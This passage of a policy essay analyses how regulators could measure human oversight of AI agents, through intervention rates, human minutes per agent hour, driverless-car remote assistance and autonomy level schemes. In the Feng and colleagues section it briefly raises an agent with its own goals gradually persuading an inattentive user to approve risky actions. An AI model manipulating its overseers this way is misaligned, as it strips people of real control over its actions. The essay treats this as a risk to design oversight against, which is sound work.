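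Anthropic thinks that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action. This explanation is plausible, but the company acknowledges others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code also requires approval for each action by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering that they can turn this off.

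The trend in the intervention rate depends on whether approvals count as interventions. According to the June study, a typical session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off about 10 actions. A new user who approves every action would intervene about 40 times per session, while an experienced user who approves nothing individually and interrupts 9% of turns would intervene about 0.4 times. As a user moved from the first habit to the second, a count that includes approvals would fall by 99%, while a count of interruptions alone would nearly double. A regulator that set a minimum intervention rate and counted approvals would class the experienced user as barely supervising, even though she may be watching more carefully than the new user.

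#### When the agent asks

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Claude grouped the reasons for these stops and interruptions, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing credentials or access (12%) or get approval before acting (11%).

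Not all of the answers involve supervision. Supplying a password, for example, only gives the agent access, while choosing between two designs directs its work. The same is true of interruptions. People interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they either had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. Those interruptions don't show that the agent had done anything wrong, and an intervention ceiling that counted them would penalize the developer even though the user had got what she wanted.

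Frequent questions don't prove good judgement either. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask things it doesn't need to know. A rate based on the number of questions doesn't measure whether they were the right ones to ask.

#### Why the human-involvement figures are upper bounds

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for tasks of minimal complexity and 67% for highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. When staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always correct, but "human involved" was sometimes wrong. Many transcripts include text by a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a message the agent has to moderate.

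So it would be safer to take the headline figure as showing that at least 27% or so of the tool calls had no human involvement visible in the record. A customer may still have staff review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. A regulator who used a similar classifier to enforce an intervention floor would mostly make mistakes in the firms' favour, by crediting them with supervision that never happened.

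The sample also counts actions rather than deployments, so busier agents count for more. Suppose nine agents take 10 actions each with a person involved, and a tenth takes 910 actions alone. A person is involved with 90% of the agents but only 9% of the actions. The better figure for a regulator depends on whether she worries more about how many firms leave agents unsupervised or about how much agents do without supervision.

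### The user's expertise

The June study shows how much the rate depends on the user. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A prompt from a novice typically set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. If we treat every prompt as an intervention for simplicity, experts intervene less than half as often per action as novices. The pattern held within every kind of work, but the effect was smaller, about 9% more actions for each step up the scale, after Anthropic controlled for factors such as the type of work, its estimated value and the model.

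Experts also got better results. Sessions rated as novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the classifier judged it successful and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' ended in verified success. Fewer prompts per action therefore went with better outcomes, probably because experts write more precise prompts and notice when the agent goes wrong.

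This doesn't prove that expertise caused the success, and the measure is somewhat circular. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A user who corrects the agent well will therefore look more expert, so the study isn't an independent measure of how often experts make corrections.

Both Anthropic studies base their Claude Code figures on interactive sessions, in which somebody is present at least at the start. They leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity, and this is a more serious gap for measuring autonomy. Agents that run on a schedule or inside other software probably have the fewest interventions, so a rate calculated without them will make agents look more closely supervised than they are.

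### OpenAI's figure for longer tasks

OpenAI reported in its September post that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. It used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI concluded that agents still need a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

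The hours in this figure estimate how long a human would take, so it uses the kind of size band described above. Fortune (2026) mistakenly reported them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", which changes the intervention rate. If an agent finishes a six-hour task in 30 minutes with one intervention, the rate is one per six hours of estimated human work but two per agent hour, which is 12 times as high.

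OpenAI's figure is also a share of tasks, not an average number of interventions. A task on which the researcher stepped in once counts the same as one on which she stepped in 20 times, so the share might not change if the average fell from 20 to two. The figure also covers only successes, so it leaves out tasks that failed despite repeated interventions and tasks that failed because nobody was paying attention. Those failures would be among the most important cases for an intervention ceiling.

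### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

An intervention rate can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because people catch fewer of them. It can also fall because people stop intervening when there was nothing wrong. If people intervene at most once per task, these causes fit into one formula:

interventions per task = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of tasks on which the agent makes a mistake that requires intervention, c is the share of those mistakes that people catch in time, and f is the share of tasks without such a mistake on which people intervene.

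Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its supervisors catch 90 of those mistakes and never intervene needlessly. The intervention rate is 0.09 per task, and the supervisors miss 10 mistakes. If the agent improves and makes only 50 mistakes, supervisors who still catch 90% of them will catch 45 and miss five. If instead the agent stays the same and tired supervisors catch only 45 of its 100 mistakes, they will miss 55. The intervention rate falls to 0.045 in both cases, but the supervisors miss 11 times as many mistakes in the second.

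The first firm's agent needs less supervision, whereas the second firm is giving less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI companies that use AI in their own research. It calls the supervision needed "oversight demand", the supervision given "oversight achieved", and the difference between them the "oversight gap". It also distinguishes "oversight capacity", the ability to oversee, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company may have plenty of capacity but not use it, because of cost or negligence.

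The demand for human oversight and the capacity to provide it can move independently. More capable agents may make fewer errors, which lowers demand. But they also work faster and produce more for people to check, and if they speed up AI progress, each research decision may carry higher stakes. Capacity may also fall, because the company employs fewer researchers or because those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code. So a company could cut its error rate per task and still have a wider gap between demand and capacity.

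Chan and colleagues track changes in demand and don't try to determine its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for more oversight. A regulator can't entirely avoid this problem, since "supervision needed" means the supervision needed to reach some standard, and somebody has to choose that standard. The same agent may need almost no supervision when drafting internal memos but would need a lot when drafting prescriptions.

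To find out whether the gap is growing or shrinking, the paper suggests tracking defects in a random sample of the AI's output, along with the kind of human review each piece received. If defects become more common under the same level of review, demand has probably risen. The comparison fails if the company's review records are inaccurate or if later checks also miss the defects. The method is also expensive, and the paper rates its feasibility as low to moderate.

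Data from *SWE-chat* illustrate why defects need to be measured along with pushback. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether they shared the coding with the agent or left all of it to the agent ("vibe coding"). But an automated scanner found that vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. Vibe coders didn't necessarily need three times the supervision, since some may have been building hobby projects where security hardly mattered, but their corrections evidently weren't keeping the vulnerabilities out.

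An experiment can show better than a log whether people intervene less because the agent needs less correction or because they are paying less attention. *Wink* (2026) tested a system that detects and automatically corrects a coding agent's misbehaviour. Engineers with the system intervened 4.2% less per session than those in the control group. The agents' failed tool calls also fell by 4.2%, and they used 5.3% fewer tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per session. Since the engineers were presumably about as attentive in both groups and the agents made fewer errors, interventions probably fell because fewer were needed. The effect is small, though, and most firms don't have a control group.

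*SWE-Together* (2026) holds the supervisor constant by using a simulated one. The researchers break real coding sessions down into the separate requests the original user made, and have a simulated user work through them with different agents. They count how often the simulated user has to correct each agent, giving explicit corrections more weight than gentle nudges. They also check how fully the simulated user's requests cover what the original user wanted, because an agent that is asked to do less could seem to need less correction.

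A simulated user may overlook flaws that a real expert would catch, and a coding test is weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices. But a regulator could use a test like this to estimate how much supervision an agent needs, then compare that estimate with the supervision recorded in a firm's logs for similar tasks. If an agent needed 20 corrections per 100 tasks in the test but gets three per 100 in use, the regulator has good reason to check whether errors are going uncorrected.

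## Measuring human minutes per agent hour

A two-second click and a two-hour repair each add one to an intervention count. A regulator can capture the difference by dividing the minutes people spend supervising or helping agents by the number of agent hours. An agent hour is one hour of running time by one agent, so ten agents running for an hour make ten agent hours. If an engineer spends 30 minutes helping an agent that runs for five hours, the rate is six human minutes per agent hour.

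### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

The measure has its roots in robotics. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich were more interested in robots that use a person's attention well than in robots that need no one. They reasoned that a robot usually performs worse the longer people leave it alone. They therefore set a minimum acceptable level of performance, such as a speed of progress towards a target, and defined neglect time as how long an unattended robot stays above it.

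Their example is a simple robot that accepts a compass direction, drives until it meets a tree or rock, and then waits. Its neglect time is shorter if the obstacles are denser, but not if the field is larger and equally cluttered. So neglect time describes a robot in a particular environment, and a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

The other quantity is interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich call it interaction effort, because much of it is thinking. Two formulas follow:

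attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand

Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. It is close to 1 for someone driving an ordinary car, who can hardly look away. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same approach to work out how much other work, or how many more robots, an operator could handle in their free time.

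Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help. Its attention demand is 10 ÷ 60, or one sixth. Its fan-out is six, meaning that one person could in theory help six such agents in turn and return to the first just as it gets stuck again.

Real agents won't take turns so neatly. If the running and helping times vary randomly around those averages (following exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory), each of the six agents spends about 19% of its time waiting for help, and the helper is also idle about 19% of the time. Olsen and Goodrich add that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, since the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who also studied one operator with several robots, assumed that the robots perform independent tasks. That assumption fails for AI agents that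 pass work to one another, because one stuck agent can hold up the rest.

Olsen and Goodrich give two ways to measure neglect time, which correspond roughly to supervision needed and supervision given. The first is to put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it makes acceptable progress unaided. The second is to time the gaps between a real user's instructions. The second method accounts for problems that a user notices but the robot can't detect, such as heading into a dead end at full speed. But its result also depends on how much the user trusts the robot.

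A regulator enforcing an intervention ceiling would want something like the first method, in which a person judges the finished work. An AI agent can make rapid progress on the wrong problem, and it would still score well on a test that only timed how long it kept going.

A long neglect time isn't always an achievement either, because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, a designer can lengthen it simply by slowing the robot down. If the agent above took 100 minutes over the same work and still needed 10 minutes of help, its attention demand would fall from one sixth to one eleventh. As with intervention counts, reporting human minutes per task, for tasks of similar size, avoids this distortion.

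### Clock hours and agent hours

The agent in the example uses 10 human minutes per clock hour. But if it idles while it gets help, it runs for only 50 minutes of that hour, so it uses 12 human minutes per agent hour. A legal rule has to specify which measure it uses.

| Minutes running alone | Minutes of help | Human minutes per clock hour | Human minutes per agent hour, if the agent idles during help |
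|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 300 |

The choice matters a great deal for a closely supervised agent, the kind an intervention floor in a tool-AI law would have to identify, but hardly matters for one that mostly works alone.

Running time is a better denominator than clock time, because clock time includes time spent waiting for help. If six agents share one helper and queue at random, the helper gives each agent only about 8 minutes per clock hour, instead of the 10 it would get without a queue. The agents look more independent, but they are only waiting longer. Help per hour of running time stays at 12 minutes. The drawback is that firms must log when each agent is idle, and some agents keep working on other parts of a job while they wait for an answer.

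### One person watching many agents

If one person spends an hour watching a single agent, the measure is 60 human minutes per agent hour. If she instead watches 20 copies of it at once, the measure drops to 3, although the agent has not changed. A firm could therefore meet a ceiling of 5 just by assigning more agents to each employee.

Whether 3 minutes is enough depends on how much help the agents need. If each needs 12 minutes per agent hour, 20 agents running continuously would need 240 human minutes every hour, or four people working without a break. One person can keep only about five running properly. If the agents stop when they get stuck, most will soon be idle, and the rate will stay at 12 or more. If they continue without help, the log will show 20 agent hours and a rate of 3. So the misleadingly low rate comes from agents that don't stop when they get stuck, which are the ones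 that most need supervision.

A partial solution is to separate the help given to individual agents from general watching. Suppose each agent gets one minute of individual help per hour. A person supervising 5 agents spends 5 minutes helping and 55 watching, while a person supervising 20 spends 20 minutes helping and 40 watching. The combined rates are 12 and 3 human minutes per agent hour, but the rate of individual help is 1 for both. A firm could report that rate along with the number of agents per person. It should also report how long agents wait for an answer, since an overloaded person will give each agent less help.

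### Which minutes to count

The result also depends on which human activities count. Suppose an agent runs for one hour. Its user spends 10 minutes writing the instructions beforehand. During the hour, she answers its questions for 5 minutes, watches it for 15 and reads her email for 40. Afterwards, she spends 20 minutes checking the work before sending it to a client.

| What counts | Human minutes per agent hour |
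|---|---|
| Answering questions | 5 |
| Answering and watching | 20 |
| Answering, watching and checking | 40 |
| All of those and writing instructions | 50 |
| All of those and waiting | 90 |

*Waiting* is the easiest to exclude. Having somebody on call is useful, but the number of agents per person already reflects that. Olsen and Goodrich treat the operator's time that a robot doesn't need as free time, and suggest measuring it by giving her a second task. If she guides a robot through a wood while counting the bullfinches nesting there, a better interface should let her count more birds without slowing the robot down.

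*Watching* is harder to measure, because nobody can tell from outside whether the watcher is concentrating or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore calculate interaction time from fan-out. The experimenter gives an operator more robots than she can handle and counts how many are working acceptably on average. Olsen and Wood also calculate interaction effort from this kind of measurement in *Fan-out*. If an agent's neglect time is 50 minutes and the measured fan-out is four, the formula gives an interaction time of about 17 minutes. If the operator was typing for only 10 of those, she probably spent the other seven thinking and switching between agents. This method could work in a licensing test but not in everyday use, where firms won't deliberately overload their staff.

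*Writing instructions* happens before the task starts, so it isn't an intervention, but it can replace one. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can run unattended for a long time if its user writes her instructions in formal logic. Writing them takes so long that the robot takes up more of her attention overall. An intervention ceiling should therefore count this time, or firms will move human work to before the start. An intervention floor should exclude it, because writing instructions in advance doesn't let anyone catch a mistake the agent makes later.

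*Checking* should count if it happens before the work takes effect. If an agent writes code alone for five hours and an engineer reviews it for two hours before release, the rate is 24 human minutes per agent hour. Leaving out the review would make the rate zero, even though the engineer examined all the code. Checks after release can't prevent the first harm, so firms should report them separately. As in the Cigna case, the time recorded can reveal that a review didn't happen, but it can't prove that a reviewer was careful.

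### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Operators of driverless cars already employ people to assist them remotely. In a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, a car can request advice from a remote worker while its software continues to drive. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators how often remote staff help, how often their input changes the car's plan, and what policies the companies have on the number of vehicles per worker.

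*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him only that the frequency "varies". Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although its remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the US, called its operator-to-vehicle ratios confidential.

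Waymo has published enough for a rough estimate of human minutes per running hour. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars, or 1.4 human minutes per car per clock hour. But the cars aren't always on the road. They drive over four million miles a week, which would take about 267,000 hours at an average of 15 miles per hour. On that assumption, the rate is about 2.6 human minutes per running hour.

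These figures measure time on duty, not time spent helping. Waymo explains in its letter that staff don't continuously monitor any car. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and return to a general pool. The 70 also include a team that deals with collisions and towing. If each request takes 30 seconds of staff time, the staffing figure is consistent with Waymo's cars getting help about 1.8 times per ride, if staff are busy half the time, or about 0.18 times, if they are busy 5% of the time.

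The website Human Progress carries a comment arguing that the ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars refutes the claim that these are "just remote-controlled cars". It does, because 70 people can't drive thousands of cars at once, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars need advice or whether the advice is good. According to Senator Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The companies say their cars ignore unsafe advice.

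The companies seem to have most of the data needed for a better figure. Aurora starts recording a session when a worker opens the assistance software. Waymo measures how long its staff take to handle requests, and Motional measures how long they take to connect and resolve them. Zoox goes furthest. According to its letter, it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Multiplying the share of time staff are busy by their total minutes on duty, then dividing by the cars' running hours, would give the human minutes of actual help per running hour.

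May Mobility objects in its letter that companies don't define these metrics in a standard way, so publishing them could mislead people. This is a fair objection to comparing the companies' current figures, but it's also a reason for a regulator to set a definition. Selective figures can also mislead. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages don't show whether the total amount of help fell, although the change could mean that Motional's cars have become much better at avoiding obstacles. Waymo's other objection, that competitors would learn about its engineering progress, is a reason to report confidentially to a regulator rather than not at all.

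Current rules mostly concern the qualifications of remote workers. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the regulations California approved on 28 April 2026 set training standards for all remote workers but require a permit only for those who drive vehicles remotely. Those who give advice need an ordinary driving licence. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says that companies must also report more data on system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled. None of these figures would measure how much human time the vehicles use.

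A newer California law, SB 1246, comes closer. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the law requires remote drivers to be in the US and hold US licences, and requires companies to report how quickly they respond to incidents. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. Response times would help identify a company with too few staff, because its vehicles would wait longer for help. At the federal level, Senator Markey's office (2026) found no standards for remote assistance as of March 2026 and announced that he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

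Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the requirement. A one-to-three ratio guarantees 20 minutes of staff time per vehicle hour if all three vehicles are running. The ratio is easy to inspect, but it only guarantees that somebody is available. Companies also get no credit for cars that need less help, so regulators have to keep revising the ratio as the cars improve.

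### Recording time inside AI companies

Remote assistants work at dedicated consoles, so each session has a clear start and end, but AI researchers switch between their own work and their agents' work all day. Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers divide their time, using software that tracks what is on their screens and AI that sorts their activities into categories. Some categories cover ordinary research, such as designing experiments and reading papers, and others cover work with AI, such as prompting coding assistants, reviewing AI output and debugging AI behaviour. The company would report the median and mean share of time spent on each category.

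Recording prompting and reviewing time separately would let a regulator include or exclude either one. It is less clear how to classify the time a researcher spends watching an agent run an experiment. It could count as work with AI or as ordinary research, since the list of ordinary research includes "running and monitoring experiments".

The proposal measures human time but not agent hours, so it supplies only the numerator of the rate. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who work 40 hours a week and spend an average of 25% of their time directing and reviewing agents. That is 60,000 human minutes a week, and if the agents run for 10,000 hours that week, the rate is 6 minutes per agent hour. A year later, the researchers spend 50% of their time this way, but the agents run for 40,000 hours a week. The rate has halved to 3 even though the staff spend twice as long on supervision, so neither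 figure alone shows how supervision has changed. The calculation also needs the mean share of time, because total hours can't be calculated from a median.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of time tracking as moderate and expect it to get easier as AI tools do more of the sorting. They include it among the most feasible ways for companies to start tracking oversight. But they don't list it among the promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments, such as AI subversion incidents and the distribution of computing power.

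They also describe several limits. The software can't record mental effort, so it wouldn't show that a researcher who spends fewer minutes reviewing AI output might be concentrating harder. It also misses time she spends thinking through a problem on the way home. Averages are hard to compare between researchers who have different skills or work on different problems, and the shares can change because the company's priorities have changed. Detailed categories could also reveal research strategy to competitors.

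Employees may object to software that watches their screens all day. May Mobility already records its remote assistants' screens throughout their shifts, but those employees do one job on restricted workstations. A researcher's screen also shows private messages and unrelated work. A company could limit the intrusion by timing only the windows in which people approve, correct or review agents' work, and reporting totals for whole teams. This method would miss supervision elsewhere, such as two colleagues discussing an agent's results at a whiteboard. The undercount would make an intervention floor harder to meet and an intervention ceiling easier to meet.

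## Level schemes, from SAE driving levels to AI agents

Intervention counts and time records need detailed logs, which firms may not keep or want to share. A level scheme needs much less information. It sorts systems into ordered, named categories by how they divide work between person and machine, so a regulator who knows a system's category knows roughly what the person is supposed to do. The best-known scheme comes from the car industry, and several schemes for AI agents resemble it.

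### The SAE driving levels

SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, first issued its levels in 2014. Its 2021 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, which engineers usually call J3016, defines six levels. They differ by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when the system can't carry on, and where the system can work. Engineers call the conditions where it can work the operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighborhood in good weather as examples.

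| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver, with help on one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | Driver, with help on both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when prompted | Limited |
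| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Everywhere |

The biggest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver has to pay attention throughout, so she is still driving. At Level 3 she can look away, as long as she takes over when the car prompts her.

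Level 3 and Level 4 cars may both prompt the driver to take over, but for different reasons. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that a Level 3 driver must respond to keep the trip safe, while a Level 4 driver must respond only if she wants to reach her destination. A log would show one intervention in each case. But if the driver slept through the prompt, the Level 3 car might crash, while the Level 4 car should stop somewhere safe before reaching her destination.

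#### Roles, not behaviour

The levels describe what the maker expects each party to do. SAE bases a person's role on the design of the system and "not necessarily" on what that person actually does. In its example, a driver uses adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that controls the car's speed, and neglects to watch the road. She still has the role of driver, and the feature is still Level 1.

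A level can't show how much supervision a system gets, and it shows only very roughly how much help the system needs. Two robotaxi services could both run Level 4 features even if one requested advice from remote staff every ten miles and the other every thousand.

J3016 doesn't classify some machine interventions, such as automatic emergency braking, as driving automation, because they are momentary and don't change the driver's role. An intervention rate counts similarly brief interventions by a person. A safety driver who grabs the wheel for two seconds adds one to the count without changing the automation level.

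The level also describes the feature in use, not the whole car. A car could have a Level 2 feature for highways and a Level 4 feature for parking garages. Its maker might advertise it as a Level 4 car, although the owner would do nearly all her driving at Level 2 or below.

#### Legal use and ordering

SAE publishes J3016 as a recommended practice that supplies a vocabulary for describing driving features consistently. A Level 3 feature carries no legal duty unless a legislature or regulator attaches one. Lawmakers who borrow the vocabulary also have to check that it fits their other laws. *Driving Automation Definitions* warns that "driving" may mean more in law than paying attention and working the controls, so a court might still treat someone who isn't driving in the everyday sense as the driver.

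The guide usefully describes a level, together with its operational design domain, as a promise the developer makes to the public. A court or regulator can hold a company to that promise, but the company chooses what to promise and may choose a low level to avoid the duties attached to a higher one. This problem comes up again with California's disengagement reports.

The levels form an ordered scale of how work is divided between the driver and the system. Each step up to Level 4 has the system either give the driver more help or take over a job the driver used to do. Level 5 adds no new job and only removes the limits on where the system works. But the order is a poor guide to which feature is better. A Level 4 shuttle that never leaves a university campus is no use to a commuter, who would get more from a Level 2 feature that works on most highways.

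The steps between SAE levels differ in size. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 adds help with a second control, while going from Level 2 to Level 3 lets the driver stop watching the road. The numbers give the order of the levels but don't measure how far apart they are.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

A driver's job is much the same on every trip, but a person might use an AI agent to write code one day and book flights the next. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) therefore define five levels by the user's role rather than the task. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

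They distinguish this from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that does calculations all night unsupervised has high autonomy but little agency. An agent that can browse, run code and edit files but keeps asking its user what to do has more agency and less autonomy. A regulator worried about harm needs to know both, but these levels cover only autonomy.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent to show that designers can choose autonomy separately from capability. At every level, the agent has the same model and tools and receives the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

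- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when she asks.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. She might analyze the data while it reads the reports, and she can take over its part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work, but asks her which literature to explore further. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take control herself.
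- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs a password, or when a consequential action needs her approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The levels don't correspond neatly to intervention rates. According to Feng and colleagues, the user and the agent communicate most often at Level 2, where they share the work. At Level 1, the agent may do so little on its own that the user has hardly anything to correct. Under an intervention floor based on corrections, a Level 1 agent could therefore count as less closely supervised than a Level 2 agent, even though the Level 1 user does most of the work.

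Regulators would also have to amend the definition of "user", because Feng and colleagues let another AI agent fill any of the five roles. This is sensible for describing multi-agent systems, but it means that an agent can be at Level 4 when its approver is software, much like the AI stand-in that answered most of the C-to-Rust translation system's requests. A law that relied on Level 4 to keep people involved would have to require a human approver.

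A human approver may not add much either. Feng and colleagues leave open how to stop users from rubber-stamping an agent's actions, and raise the worse possibility that an agent with its own goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky ones. The agent would still be classified as Level 4 even though the user had lost control of it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the SAE driving levels to AI agents. They treat autonomy as one of four properties, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent make it one of five dimensions of "agenticness", along with interaction with the environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. Neither approach describes the whole agent with a single number, but this leaves a regulator with several numbers to deal with.

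### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's other data so that other developers and agents could read it.

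To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a better argument. A change in the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains the ability to edit a database may have new reasons to ask for approval, so the developer would have to return to the certifier.

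Feng and colleagues argue for certificates partly because they object to pass/fail tests. Some AI companies' safety frameworks depend on whether a system can complete a risky task, such as earning its own money, without help. Feng and colleagues imagine a Level 5 agent that succeeds at this and a Level 4 agent that fails because it needs permission. If the user can give that permission with one click, the two agents are about equally risky, even though only the first crosses the threshold. A certifier could instead look at how much help an agent needs to succeed, and treat the need for a click as weaker evidence of safety than the need for an hour of expert advice.

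A certificate resembles an intervention floor because it is meant to guarantee some human involvement, though it covers only the agent's behavior. The certifier can confirm that an agent stops and asks before paying an invoice, but the customer's staff can still approve every payment without reading it.

#### How a certifier could test for the level

Feng and colleagues also sketch an "assisted evaluation" for finding an agent's level. The evaluator first sets a required success rate, and the agent then attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches that rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a user gives the kind of help an approver would give, then the kind a consultant would give, and so on until the agent succeeds. The user records the help, and the evaluator assigns the level from that record.

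Suppose the required rate is 90%. The agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 75% with approvals and rejections, and 93% with a consultant's advice, so it is at Level 3. This method measures the supervision an agent needs almost directly, which isn't possible with intervention logs.

The result depends on the required success rate. If the evaluator had required only 60%, the same agent would have been at Level 5. The method also takes a lot of testing, since a Level 1 agent needs five rounds, although Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and working from there.

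A more serious problem with using this test for certificates is that it puts two different kinds of agent at Level 3. One needs a consultant because its developer made it stop and ask for advice, the other because it makes mistakes that only a consultant can fix. The first is safe to leave with an inattentive user, at least in the sense that it will wait. The second may never stop, so a certificate limiting it to Level 3 would be falsely reassuring. The certifier should therefore also check what happens when the agent needs help and nobody answers. The autonomy case could include this, since Feng and colleagues want it to contain proof of how the agent interacts with its user.

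### Scoring autonomy from code

Cihon and colleagues inspected five attributes in agents' code, one of which was the setting for human input in the AutoGen framework. Two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight: how the developer arranges the interactions between agents, how the agents consult people, and how well people can see what is going on. Each attribute has a lower, middle and higher grade of autonomy.

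The researchers mostly looked for particular settings in the code. One setting determines whether the agent runs its code inside a Docker container, a sealed-off software environment that keeps it from altering the computer it runs on. Another limits the number of rounds in a conversation between agents, and an agent with no such limit gets the higher grade for that attribute.

Eight of the ten applications in the pilot got the higher grade for actions, because they could run arbitrary code. Seven got it for environment, and only three for how their agents interacted. All ten at least logged what their agents did. Cihon and colleagues think this may be because the applications were open-source projects for developers, who tend to care about transparency. They note that closed products might give logs to developers but not to users.

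Agreement among the three raters was reasonable overall (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64) but varied widely, from 0.67 for interactions between agents to 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a problem because a regulator would most want to know what an agent can do. Actions were hard to judge because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, and the relevant code may be anywhere.

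The pilot also found that most developers kept the framework's default oversight settings, although Composio consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protected container. This suggests that safer defaults could be an inexpensive way to regulate agents. If a few frameworks underlie thousands of agents, changing their defaults could affect more agents than inspectors could check individually, but ten applications are too few to be confident about this.

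Feng and colleagues don't think inspecting an agent's code can fully establish the user's role, because code doesn't show how people supervise the agent in practice. Cihon and colleagues accept this limitation and propose comparing inspection results with tests of running agents. A regulator could combine the two methods by inspecting the code of 1,000 agents, then spending its testing budget on the 50 that can run any code and never consult a person.

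A statute that referred to "Level 4 autonomy" without naming a scheme would be close to meaningless, because the schemes compared in Cihon and colleagues' appendix define Level 4 differently. A Level 4 car handles its own failures, while a Level 4 medical robot makes decisions under human oversight. In a scheme based on human oversight of AI, Level 4 means that the AI acts and then informs a person, and in one based on the length of tasks, it means that the AI can do a day's work.

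### Epoch AI's scale

The schemes so far classify a feature or an agent. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, proposes classifying tasks instead. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its task descriptions are too general for tracking the automation of AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer scientists is to "[a]nalyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

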